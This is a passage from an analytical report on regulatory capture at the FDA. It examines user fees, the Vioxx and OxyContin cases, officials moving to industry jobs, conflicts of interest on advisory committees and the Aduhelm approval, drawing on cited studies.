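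Approvals also surge before dates that no company negotiated. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) studied approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. They found that 18.64 percent came in December, more than twice the share expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays, and the drugs approved in these surges had more reports of serious harm. They think that officials hurry to finish pending work before these dates. The results make it more plausible that haste harms the quality of review, but less plausible that industry money is the main cause of the haste.

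The deadline effect is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Calling it capture is harder to justify. Carpenter and Moss require deliberate action by industry, and the industry did press for deadlines. But patient groups also wanted quicker decisions, and a company gains little from a drug it later has to withdraw. For the effect to count as capture, the public would also have to be worse off overall, which depends on how much it gained from getting drugs sooner.

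### The value of faster access

In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2005) estimated how much the fee laws had sped up approval and what producers and patients gained from having the drugs earlier. They put the health gain at 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. To set an upper limit on the harm, they blamed the laws for all the damage done by drugs that companies submitted under the first two fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. That came to about 56,000 years of life, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the gain.

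The estimate of harm leaves out the many drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (Cassie Frank and colleagues, 2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law over 16 years of follow-up. Of the drugs approved before the law, 21.2 per 100 gained a black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, and the rate rose to 26.7 per 100 for those approved after it. The rise could mean that the FDA approved riskier drugs, or that it became better at spotting dangers or more willing to warn about them.

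Even if Philipson and colleagues are right about the benefits, their study does not show that industry had to provide the money. The fee laws paid for more reviewers as well as setting deadlines. Employment at the FDA's drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and Congress could have hired the same people with tax revenue. Patients would then have had much of the benefit without the FDA depending on companies for funding.

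### Vioxx

Critics of user fees often cite Vioxx, Merck's painkiller for arthritis. Merck applied for approval in November 1998, and the FDA granted it in May 1999, three days before the six-month priority deadline. About 20 million Americans took the drug. Merck withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues later estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

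The timing of the approval fits the pattern in the deadline studies. The FDA's medical reviewer had also written that there was not enough data to tell whether Vioxx endangered the heart. A few more months of review would not have resolved this, because the first strong warning came from VIGOR, a trial of about 8,000 patients whose results arrived in 2000. Even the 10-month deadline for a standard drug would have passed in September 1999. To detect the danger before approval, the FDA would have had to refuse approval until a large trial was complete, which was more evidence than it normally required for a painkiller.

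The agency's response to the VIGOR trial is harder to defend. Patients on Vioxx had at least four times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. The FDA wanted a warning on the label, but it and Merck did not agree on the wording until April 2002, and the new text went into a less prominent section than the agency had first proposed. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency could not dictate the wording of a label and had to negotiate it. The FDA also could not normally order a company to run a new safety trial of a drug already on sale.

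Weak powers after approval therefore explain much of the delay, but not all of it. The FDA could have publicly threatened to withdraw its approval, and few companies would have wanted to test that threat. Graham told the Senate in 2004 that the office that approved a drug also decided how to respond to later signs of danger, and was slow to accept that it might have been wrong. Under Carpenter's model, in which a regulator guards its reputation, we would expect the same reluctance even in an agency that received no money from industry.

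The fees did contribute in one indirect way. The Congressional Research Service explains that the 1992 law let the FDA spend them only on work between a company's application and the agency's decision. Later renewals gradually extended them to safety monitoring after approval. So for much of the time Vioxx was on sale, industry money expanded the staff who approved drugs much more than the staff who watched for harm afterwards. That bias in the agency's priorities came from the bargain with industry, but it is different from leniency towards Merck.

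After the withdrawal, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, to examine the whole system. In *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), the institute's committee blamed scarce resources, weak powers over drugs after approval and a troubled culture inside the drug centre. It also thought that fees with conditions attached weakened the FDA's credibility and public accountability, and preferred to fund drug safety from general taxation. If the fees continued, the committee wanted Congress to relax the limits on how the FDA could spend them and add safety goals to the goals for speed.

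When Congress renewed the fees in 2007, it also gave the FDA power to require label changes and safety studies after approval, a power the agency had lacked in its dealings with Merck. The five-year renewal gives the industry regular influence over the FDA, but in 2007 it also gave Congress a convenient way to strengthen regulation.

### The agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current fee law, the seventh version of PDUFA, expires on September 30, 2027. Preparations for the eighth version began with a public meeting on July 14, 2025, according to the FDA's *PDUFA VIII*. The agency then negotiated with industry for more than a year and consulted other groups, according to the law firm Akin's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

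According to RAPS, subgroups from the FDA and industry agreed on draft wording for the letter and exchanged proposals on how to adjust the fees for inflation. One subgroup wanted a "mutual accountability framework", arguing that the programme's success depended on both parties. People who worry about cultural capture would notice that this is how partners speak, though it may also be a fair description of how drug review works. Technical talks had ended by May 15, 2026, according to the American Action Forum's *Weekly Checkup*, which described the package as more evolutionary than revolutionary.

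The FDA published the proposed PDUFA VIII commitment letter on August 14, 2026. Its main change to the deadlines concerns factory inspections, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains. If an inspection before approval finds faults that could lead to a refusal, the company may request a meeting about its corrections, and the FDA may then extend its deadline once, by three months. This would relieve some pressure to decide before the company has fixed the problem, but it would not help reviewers who needed more time to settle a safety warning.

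Other proposals would give companies earlier advice. The FDA would give priority to questions about the design of the trials on which an approval mainly depends. It would also make several pilot schemes part of its routine work, including ones on new measures of benefit in rare diseases and on "real-world evidence", which comes from ordinary medical care instead of controlled trials. Better advice could prevent badly designed trials, but industry might also influence the FDA's view of good evidence through these commitments. The agency would also keep funding Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale.

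The letter also provides for an outside assessment of first-round reviews, intended to reduce avoidable refusals, missed deadlines and extensions. The assessors would examine the timing and basis of the FDA's decisions and its communication with companies. Arnold & Porter's account of their task does not mention the later safety of the drugs. Including later safety in the assessment would help settle the argument over near-deadline approvals that began in 2008.

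Changes to the fees themselves need legislation. Companies would pay half the application fee if their data included at least one early-stage US trial that began after October 1, 2027. Only American companies would qualify for the small-business waiver. If a drug had been exempt from the application fee because it treated a rare disease, the company would pay half the full fee when it first sought approval of the drug for a more common disease.

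BIO supports the agreement and wants Congress to renew the law on time. The public comment period closed on October 16, 2026, and the FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by January 15, 2027. Congress can still change the terms, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), but it has rarely done so. After the November midterm elections, a senior FDA official said the results were unlikely to affect the renewal (RAPS, *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*). If Congress does not act by the end of September 2027, the FDA will lose its authority to collect the fees that pay for about three-quarters of its drug review.

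## Officials who leave for the firms they regulated

User fees go to the FDA as a whole, so a reviewer gains nothing personally from them by approving a drug, but a later job in industry would benefit the reviewer directly. According to Yang's doctoral dissertation, *The FDA Revolving Door* (2023), Janet Woodcock, the former head of the FDA's drug centre, has said that drug companies can pay the agency's staff twice as much as the agency does. Critics of the revolving door, the movement of staff between an agency and the firms it regulates, worry that the prospect of such a job affects how officials treat companies while they still work at the agency.

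### Two ways to earn a job offer

Officials who hope to work in industry might go easy on possible employers, to show goodwill or at least avoid making enemies. Yang calls this the leniency effect. They might instead be unusually thorough, because companies want recruits who understand the review process and are hard to fool. In that case, which Yang calls the human capital effect, the revolving door makes regulation stricter. The prospect of a better salary later may also draw able people into modestly paid government posts.

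Both effects can occur in the same person. The economist Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at credit rating agencies, private companies that grade debt, and found that those who left for investment banks had been more accurate than their peers. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, they were less accurate about the companies that later employed them, though Kempf had few such cases.

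Former officials may also help their new employers by lobbying old colleagues or explaining how those colleagues think. This is separate from how they behaved in office, because even an official who was scrupulous there can do it after leaving.

Counting how many officials leave does not distinguish between these explanations. Suppose a reviewer approves eight in ten drugs from the company that later hires her, while the agency approves six in ten overall. She may be generous to everyone, or the company's drugs may be better than most. She may also have wanted to work there because she shares the company's view of the science. To isolate favouritism, a researcher would compare her decisions on this company's drugs with her decisions on other companies' drugs, and with her colleagues' decisions on the same company's drugs. If she was lenient, the drugs she approved should turn out worse. To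 test for the influence of former officials, a researcher would instead compare a company's results before and after it hires one. If approvals become easier to get but the products do not improve, influence is a possible explanation.

### How many leave for industry

Genevieve Kanter and Daniel Carpenter (2023) traced the careers of 766 political appointees between 2004 and 2020 at the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA and the CDC. USC Schaeffer Center's *Study of “Revolving Door” in Washington Shows One-Third of HHS Appointees Leave* reports that 15 percent came directly from private industry and 32 percent left for it. The share leaving for industry did not depend on the president's party, although Republican presidents appointed more people from industry.

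The CDC had the highest share of departures to industry, at 54 percent. This is surprising for an agency that licenses so little, but the CDC has had few political appointees at any one time, so a few people's career moves can change the percentage substantially.

These figures cover agency heads, senior administrators and their aides, but not the career scientists who review drugs. Those scientists stay longer and make most of the technical judgements. An appointee may influence policy on a whole class of products without reading an application.

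Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016) followed 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs at the FDA between 2001 and 2010. Twenty-six had left the agency, and 15 of those went to work or consult for the drug industry, according to HealthDay. The number may be higher, because the researchers could not trace eight of the other 11 who left. In Time's *Is the FDA Too Cozy With Drug Companies?*, Prasad doubted that there was open collusion but worried that reviewers who hoped to work in the industry later would be less likely to be firm with companies.

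Yang found a lower rate in a larger group. Of 724 drug reviewers with usable career records on LinkedIn, 142 (about 20 percent) had left for companies that applied for approval of new drugs between 2009 and 2019. About half of the 724 were still at the FDA in May 2021. The rate may differ from Bien and Prasad's because cancer is a busy field for drug companies, or because Yang included statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists as well as doctors.

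Few reviewers seem to join a company whose application they handled. Yang's data contain 7,352 pairings of a reviewer with an application, and the applicant later hired the reviewer in only 32 of them. However, according to a 2023 law review article by Laura Karas, the journal *Science* investigated 16 FDA medical examiners who had left and found that 11 took jobs with companies they had regulated. That sample excluded examiners who stayed at the agency, and a company that an examiner had "regulated" may have submitted many drugs that the examiner never saw.

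Karas cites news reports that all but one of the former FDA commissioners from the early 1980s to 2019 later held a position in the drug industry. Scott Gottlieb joined Pfizer's board within four months of announcing his resignation in 2019. His successor, Stephen Hahn, went to Flagship Pioneering, the investment firm that founded Moderna. The FDA had authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine during Hahn's tenure. Karas does not accuse any of these officials of acting improperly.

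### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide how much protection an inventor receives. Law firms file most of the applications and often hire former examiners. Tabakovic and Wollmann's *Revolving doors and regulatory capture* covers more than a million applications and over 10,000 examiners between 2001 and 2015, about 1,000 of whom left to practise patent law. Chicago Booth reports that the examiners who left had granted 10 to 16 percent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

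The result holds after allowing for how generous each examiner was in general and how successful each firm was. Examiners also handle only narrow types of technology, so a shared enthusiasm for one kind of invention is an unlikely explanation. The favouritism disappeared during the dot-com bust and the Great Recession, when firms hired few people, and returned afterwards. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received about 25 percent fewer citations, which suggests the examiners held them to a lower standard.

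An examiner might still have joined a particular firm because its applications were good. To address this, Tabakovic and Wollmann used the location of examiners' universities, which predicts where they will later want to work. Examiners who eventually left granted more patents to firms near their old universities. Those who stayed in government did not, so fondness for a region alone does not explain the pattern, though it could explain part of it if the examiners most attached to a region are also the ones who leave government to return there. Citations are also an imperfect measure of whether an examiner should have granted a patent, because they reflect how much later inventors built on it.

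Tabakovic and Wollmann think that explicit deals are very rare and that an unspoken rule against antagonizing potential employers is enough to influence examiners. A firm that hires examiners it likes may therefore weaken the patent system without intending to, which would not meet Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition of capture.

The study may also overstate how much favouritism to expect at the FDA. A patent examiner makes many similar decisions and can favour a firm in some of them without attracting attention. At the FDA, a team of specialists reviews a drug and supervisors then consider their reports, so one lenient reviewer has less power over the result.

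### Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission

The best-known contrary evidence comes from research on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who left for private law firms had won tougher settlements than their peers. Chicago Booth quotes deHaan's explanation that the lawyers were "signaling their talent". He also acknowledges that they may have picked cases that were easy to win or declined to pursue certain companies. Data on how the SEC chooses and assigns its cases are not available.

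Tabakovic and Wollmann suggest that law firms may also hire the lawyers they least want to face again. They add that the result was reversed for SEC lawyers based in Washington, at least in criminal investigations. The result also may not carry over to drug review. A law firm sells skill in fighting the SEC, so it has an obvious use for an aggressive lawyer, but a drug company wants its products approved and may not reward a reviewer for refusing them.

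Both studies classify officials by where they eventually worked, but *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) looks at people still in government. Federal law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on behalf of a new employer for one year after they leave. The ban applies only to people whose basic pay reaches a threshold ($172,400 in 2021). Officials who want to keep open the option of a lobbying job therefore have a reason to turn down a raise or promotion that would take them over the threshold.

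In their model, the largest share of potential pay that an official would give up to stay below the threshold is

λθτ / (r − µ).

Here λ is the yearly rate of outside offers, θ is the value of private pay relative to government pay, and τ is the share of that value that the ban destroys. The discount rate is r, and µ is the growth rate of pay. As an invented example, suppose an official can expect an offer about once every ten years (λ = 0.1), the private job is worth one and a half times the government one (θ = 1.5), and the ban destroys 2 percent of its value (τ = 0.02). If r − µ is 0.05, the official would give up as much as 6 percent of potential pay.

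Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that at 33 of 166 agencies, an unusual number of salaries fell just below the threshold that triggers the ban. SEC staff were exempt from the ban until 2014, and the pattern appeared there only after the exemption ended. This is good evidence that some officials plan for a move to the private sector years before they make it.

The end of the exemption also let researchers test how such plans affect enforcement. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied 581 SEC enforcement lawyers with salaries within $5,000 of the threshold. Once the ban took effect, lawyers above the threshold became more likely to bring cases than those below it. They conclude that the lure of outside jobs had made lawyers lenient. However, in their simplest comparison, activity among lawyers above the threshold hardly changed, while activity among those below it fell sharply. The ban also gave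 lawyers who planned to leave a reason to keep their pay below the threshold. It may therefore have changed who was in each group without changing how any individual lawyer behaved.

The FDA is among the agencies with no cluster. FDA staff may care little about industry jobs, but the formula allows another explanation. If a drug company values a reviewer's knowledge more than their contact with former colleagues, the ban hardly hurts the reviewer. τ is then close to zero, and the reviewer has no reason to avoid the threshold, however attractive the job.

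### Drug reviewers at the FDA

There is little direct evidence on whether the revolving door affects drug approvals. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, searched for peer-reviewed studies from 1990 to 2025 and found none that tested this. Their search did not cover dissertations such as Yang's, which linked the 724 reviewers to 1,121 drug applications.

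Yang judged leniency by whether the FDA approved a drug without first refusing it and by how many reports of harm the drug drew once it was on sale. Yang measured effort by the length of the review. Comparing applications from the same company, Yang found that reviewers who later left for industry were no more likely than others to work on drugs that won approval at the first attempt. The drugs they reviewed took about 15 days longer, against an average of 489 days, and drew more reports of harm.

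Senior reviewers, such as team leaders and directors, who later left for industry had worked on drugs with more reports of harm but had not taken longer to review them. Junior reviewers who left had taken longer, but their drugs did not have more reports of harm. Yang explains this difference by what each group can offer an employer. A senior official can sway a decision but has little spare time, while a junior official has time but would have to persuade colleagues to relax a standard.

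Yang then applied the patent study's geographical test. Reviewers who left for industry took longer to review drugs from companies near their first industry employer or their old university, and those drugs had more reports of harm. Other reviewers showed no such pattern for companies near their old universities.

Yang could not see whether leavers were slower to reject bad drugs, because the FDA keeps applications confidential until it approves them. Reports of harm also depend on how many people take a drug and how ill they are. Yang adjusted for the number of Medicare patients using each drug, but the controls described in the dissertation do not include the disease each drug treats. Complex drugs for very sick people take longer to review and produce more reports of harm. If industry most wants to hire the reviewers of such drugs, both of Yang's main results could appear even if leavers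 behaved no differently from other reviewers. The geographical test makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because companies in the same region often work on similar diseases.

Yang also excluded the 32 cases in which a company later hired the official who had reviewed it, to avoid other influences on the result. The findings concern companies that a reviewer might have liked to join but did not. They are a reason to suspect some leniency among senior staff, but weaker than the evidence from patents.

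Yang's results on what happens after officials join companies are more favourable to the revolving door. Companies with more former FDA reviewers on staff were more likely to win approval at the first attempt, and their drugs had fewer reports of harm. Recruits with experience in junior FDA roles accounted for the improvement in safety. Experience in senior roles was associated with more first-time approvals but no clear improvement in the drugs. This is consistent with former senior officials using their connections, though they might simply know how to prepare a convincing application. Companies may also recruit former officials when they already expect to submit a strong product, an objection that Kalmenovitz and colleagues raise against studies of this type.

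### OxyContin

Critics most often cite the case of Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who oversaw the review of OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller. The FDA approved the drug in December 1995 with a label stating that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". The manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, had done no clinical studies to support that claim, but its sales representatives used it to reassure doctors. Users soon found that crushing a tablet released the whole dose at once. In 2001 the FDA removed the sentence and added a black-box warning.

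Wright left the FDA after the approval, worked briefly for another drug company and joined Purdue in 1998. The journalist Patrick Radden Keefe later reported on a 2006 memo by federal prosecutors investigating Purdue. According to the memo, Purdue employees had rented a room near the FDA and spent several days there helping Wright with the review. Wright's first-year pay at Purdue was nearly $400,000, according to Keefe.

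No published record shows that Purdue offered Wright a job, or that Wright sought one, while the FDA was considering the drug. The claim that Wright approved the label in return for a job, or in the hope of one, is therefore an inference from the order of events. The sentence also has an innocent explanation. The FDA has since said it expected slow release to discourage abuse, partly because a similar morphine product, MS Contin, had been on sale since 1987 without significant reports of abuse. Wright's review also contains findings that a reviewer trying to please Purdue would have had little reason to write. It concluded that OxyContin had no significant advantage over ordinary oxycodone except that patients took it less often, and it advised limits on promotion against competitors.

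The case meets part of Carpenter and Moss's standard. A label should not make a safety claim without evidence, and OxyContin's made one that favoured Purdue. If the memo is accurate, Purdue also took deliberate steps to influence the review. Those steps may be a case of information capture, but they would be just as troubling if Wright had never worked for Purdue. His later job makes a corrupt motive more plausible but doesn't prove it. His career drew attention because OxyContin turned out so badly. Reviewers who approve a good drug and then join its manufacturer are rarely noticed, so famous cases are a poor guide to how often the revolving door does harm.

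### What departing officials may do

Federal law does not stop reviewers from joining a company whose drug they reviewed. As the Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, “Revolving Door,” Laws* (2012) explains, it mainly restricts former officials from representing a private employer before the government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues set out the main bans on contacting a former agency:

| Who | Subject of the contact | Length of ban |
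|---|---|---|
| Any former employee | A particular matter the person worked on | Permanent |
| Any former employee | A matter pending under the person's responsibility in the last year of service | Two years |
| Senior staff above the pay threshold | Any matter on which they seek official action | One year |

Breaking these rules is a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison if the breach is wilful. Officials must also withdraw from matters affecting a company while negotiating a job with it.

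None of this prevents former officials from advising a new employer on how to deal with their old agency. For *Revolving door*, Doshi (2024) obtained emails that the FDA's ethics staff had sent to two officials leaving for Moderna, Doran Fink and Jaya Goswami. Both had worked on reviews of COVID-19 vaccines, and Goswami had reviewed Moderna's. The staff told them that the law did not prohibit "working 'behind the scenes'". A lobbyist for the consumer group Public Citizen called this a "critical, critical loophole", because a former official could run a whole lobbying campaign as long as someone else contacted the agency.

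The FDA's spokesperson replied that such work is not necessarily lobbying, according to BMJ Group's *Practice highlights “critical loophole” in the revolving door* (2024). Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, told Doshi that the ethics staff were just doing their job by explaining the law. He was more troubled by the law itself, particularly where former officials direct work on a matter they once handled for the government. At Moderna, Goswami worked on a vaccine against RSV, another respiratory virus. BMJ Group's *The BMJ reveals how lax rules enable a revolving door culture* (2023) noted that the vaccine's application would probably go to the FDA office that both officials had left.

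In June 2024 members of Congress introduced bills to bar former health officials from the boards of drug and device manufacturers. None had passed when Doshi's article appeared the following month. Such a ban would have kept Gottlieb off Pfizer's board, but it would not have stopped Fink or Goswami from joining Moderna as employees.

President Biden's 2021 ethics pledge came closer to addressing the problem. It barred senior political appointees, for a year after they left government, from helping others make contacts that the appointees could not make themselves. The pledge never applied to career reviewers, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

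Longer bans might achieve little while officials can avoid them by limiting their pay. Wirsching found in *Sorting for K Street* that congressional staff also kept their salaries below the level that triggers a one-year lobbying ban. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that extending the federal ban for senior officials from one year to two would reduce leniency by about 0.5 percent and the supply of people willing to work in government by 0.13 percent. These estimates come from agencies where salaries cluster below the threshold, so they do not cover the FDA.

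## Outside advisers and evidence supplied by the applicant

Outside advisers to the FDA may be earning money from drug companies while they advise it, whereas the agency's own reviewers have to leave before they can. The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, panels of outside experts who discuss a product in public and often vote on whether the agency should approve it. The votes do not bind the FDA, but it usually follows them. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the agency went against 16 percent of votes between 2020 and 2024. A company could influence a committee through members who have financial ties to it, or through the evidence the whole committee sees.

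### How the FDA chooses and screens advisers

*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how committee members are chosen. The FDA generally invites nominations and appoints standing members for up to four years, though the health secretary and the FDA commissioner can also choose members themselves. Each of the two committees that review opioids, for example, has places for 11 voting members, one of whom represents consumers. The agency can add temporary members who know the disease under discussion. A committee may also include an industry representative, who cannot vote and does not have to meet the conflict-of-interest rules. In April 2025 the FDA said it would stop giving committee seats to company employees where the law allowed, which removed a visible tie to industry without changing who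 could vote.

Before a meeting, committee members must disclose any investments, grants, contracts and other relationships connected with its topic, as well as the related financial interests of a spouse or dependent child. If FDA staff find a financial conflict, they can exclude the member or seek a waiver. The agency may grant one if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the member's advice, or if the committee's need for the member outweighs the conflict. It must publish the size of the interest and the reasons for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting. In January 2025, for instance, the FDA let a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms vote on an injection for leg pain.

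A member may also have a tie that is not a legal conflict but could make a reasonable person doubt the member's impartiality. The FDA can authorise such members to take part but does not publish these decisions. Its officials told GAO that federal ethics rules generally forbid disclosure.

The FDA excludes few advisers for conflicts of interest. It sent 496 invitations for 17 meetings of the opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025. Members stood aside or were excluded 15 times, and the agency granted one waiver and seven authorisations. These numbers could mean that few members had serious conflicts or that the FDA's test was lenient. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the agency withdrew its published ten-step test in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. GAO asked the FDA to set a deadline for new guidance, and the health department agreed.

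### Two readings of one set of data

*How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (HHS OIG, 2025), a report by the health department's inspector general, explains that the law makes the applicant prove its case, so the applicant supplies most of the evidence that a committee sees, including the plan for analysing it. If the government ran the trials instead, taxpayers would have to pay for them, including the many that fail. A body that licensed AI models on the basis of developers' own safety tests would depend on applicants in a similar way.

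At a committee meeting, members usually hear two readings of the same data, one from the company's employees and paid consultants and one from the FDA. The FDA also sets the agenda and writes the questions for the vote. Its reading is the members' main protection against information capture, but even a careful review cannot supply the results of a trial that the company never ran.

### Do members with ties vote for the company?

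Peter Lurie worked for the consumer group Public Citizen before joining the FDA. In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (2006), he and his colleagues examined 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but members recused themselves only about 1 percent of the time.

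The team found 76 meetings with a suitable vote on a particular drug and recounted those votes without the people with conflicts of interest. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four. The other meetings had no voters with conflicts. The recount did not change the majority decision at any meeting.

Defenders of the system welcomed this result. In the Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, John Calfee, an economist who sometimes consulted for industry, said conflicts on the committees were "apparently not very important". Lurie replied that nobody would accept such conflicts on a jury, and that members can influence the people sitting next to them, which a recount cannot detect. And 34 of the 76 votes were unanimous, so removing a few members could not have changed their outcomes.

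A meeting outside the study shows that conflicts can matter in a close vote. In 2005 a committee considered the risks of three painkillers from the class that includes Vioxx. Members who had received consulting fees from the manufacturers cast 93 percent of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the votes of the members who had conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

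*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used much more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It reports its results as odds ratios, which compare the odds of a yes vote in two groups. The odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If 60 percent of members without ties vote for a drug, their odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. An odds ratio of 2 for members with ties would double the odds to 3, meaning 75 percent of them vote yes. The table applies Pham-Kanter's ratios to the same invented starting point of 60 percent.

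| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Share voting for the company if 60 percent of members without ties do |
|---|---|---|
| To the applicant only | 1.49 | 69 percent |
| To the applicant and its competitors | 1.16 | 64 percent |
| Service on advisory boards for the applicant only | 4.97 | 88 percent |

The figure for members with ties to both the applicant and its competitors is close enough to 1 that the difference could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the other two figures.

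Only exclusive ties seem to matter, perhaps because an expert who works for several companies depends less on any one of them, and a vote that pleases one client may hurt another. But companies also tend to recruit advisers who already believe in their approach, and those advisers might vote for the drug without being paid. The study cannot separate the two explanations, but under either one, people who advise only the applicant are poor judges of its product.

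Other results are less consistent. Lurie and colleagues found that advisory committee members with ties to a competitor were about 20 percent more likely to vote for the drug, even though approval might reduce that competitor's sales. They found no clear effect of ties to the applicant, but only 11 meetings allowed a test. They suggest that any industry tie may reflect a generally favourable attitude to industry, which would be closer to cultural capture than to a purchased vote.

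*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, committee members with conflicts were less likely to vote for approval. Members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, predicted votes better than money did.

The evidence therefore suggests bias among members with ties only to the applicant, but not among everyone who has worked for industry. This bias probably has little effect on results in most cases, because few members have conflicts. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, in The Milbank Quarterly, reports that about 13 percent of members had a reported conflict at the median meeting, which is one or two people on a committee of 11.

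### The cost of excluding members with conflicts

In 2007 Congress capped the number of conflict-of-interest waivers the FDA could grant to advisers, and waivers became less common from late 2008. Congress removed the cap in 2012. *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration* (Khan, Elsolh and colleagues, 2021) examines the committee on gastrointestinal drugs. Members with conflicts cast about a third of the committee's votes between 1996 and 2005, but no more than about a tenth in any later five-year period. The study found no link between conflicts and how members voted, but its sample of 476 votes was too small to rule out a substantial bias.

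The restrictions may have reduced the committees' expertise. Cooper and Golec report that the average expertise of members fell sharply after the 2007 law and that votes for approval became more common. Companies want advice from leading specialists, so a rule that excludes their consultants can exclude the people best able to spot a flaw in a trial. Even before the law, one committee had no cardiologist present when it considered whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar harmed the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest.

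This does not prove that the law caused the extra votes for approval, because the drugs the FDA brought to its committees may also have changed. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of 16 committees already kept their conflict rates at or below 20 percent, which suggests that the FDA could find independent experts if it tried hard enough. Pham-Kanter's results suggest a narrower rule, which would exclude people who work only for the applicant but be more lenient toward those with ties to several companies.

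### Patients, consumers and the public hearing

Conflict rules for scientific members of FDA advisory committees do not cover members of the public who speak at meetings. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose their financial interests but does not require it. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies of conflicts on the committees. The results for voting members were mixed, but public speakers with financial conflicts were consistently more likely to support the drug, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. Conflicts among members seem to have become less common after 2007, but the review found no such decline among speakers.

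A larger study by Rand and colleagues covered 1,481 testimonies at meetings between 2015 and 2023, according to HealthDay. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where some of the researchers work, reports that 43 percent of speakers declared a conflict. Most speakers supported approval, especially those with a conflict and those who had used the drug or whose relatives had.

Lurie and colleagues counted 47 occasions on which an applicant had flown a speaker to a meeting. These speakers may have been sincere. A patient whom a drug has helped has good reason to speak for it and may need the company's help to pay for the journey. But a company has no reason to pay for someone its drug failed to help. In this form of information capture, the committee may hear only true stories and still get a misleading impression of how well the drug works.

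Patient and consumer representatives have more influence than public speakers because they sit on the committee. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received money from drug companies. At 11 percent, such a group received money from the company whose drug was under review.

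Many representatives did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz note that the FDA's disclosure form covers such ties in a section headed "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2 percent of the form. They did not test whether the ties affected anyone's vote. A charity that accepts industry money may still oppose a company's drug, and its members may know more about living with the disease than anyone else in the room.

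### Aduhelm

Consumer representatives with links to industry-funded groups attended 89 percent of the nervous system drugs committee's meetings in the study, a particularly high rate. Yet in November 2020 none of the committee's members voted to recommend Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA approved it despite the vote.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials of the drug after an independent committee found them unlikely to succeed. Two months later Alfred Sandrock, the company's head of research, discussed the data at a conference with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, and in June the agency and the company formed a working group to examine the results.

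Congressional staff spent 18 months investigating what followed. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022), counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. The true total is unknown because the FDA did not keep a clear record. Frequent contact is not improper in itself. The agency told Fortune (2022) that its job was "to frequently interact with companies" to get the information it needed.

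The way the FDA prepared the committee's evidence is harder to defend. It wrote the briefing document jointly with Biogen, which it had previously done only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. FDA statisticians had raised concerns about Aduhelm's inconsistent results, and the congressional staff found that the document did not adequately represent this disagreement inside the agency. The collaboration also let Biogen see the FDA's responses early. At one point FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph the agency had drafted and move it into the company's own section. Committee members were supposed to receive two independent readings of the company's data, and the joint document weakened that protection.

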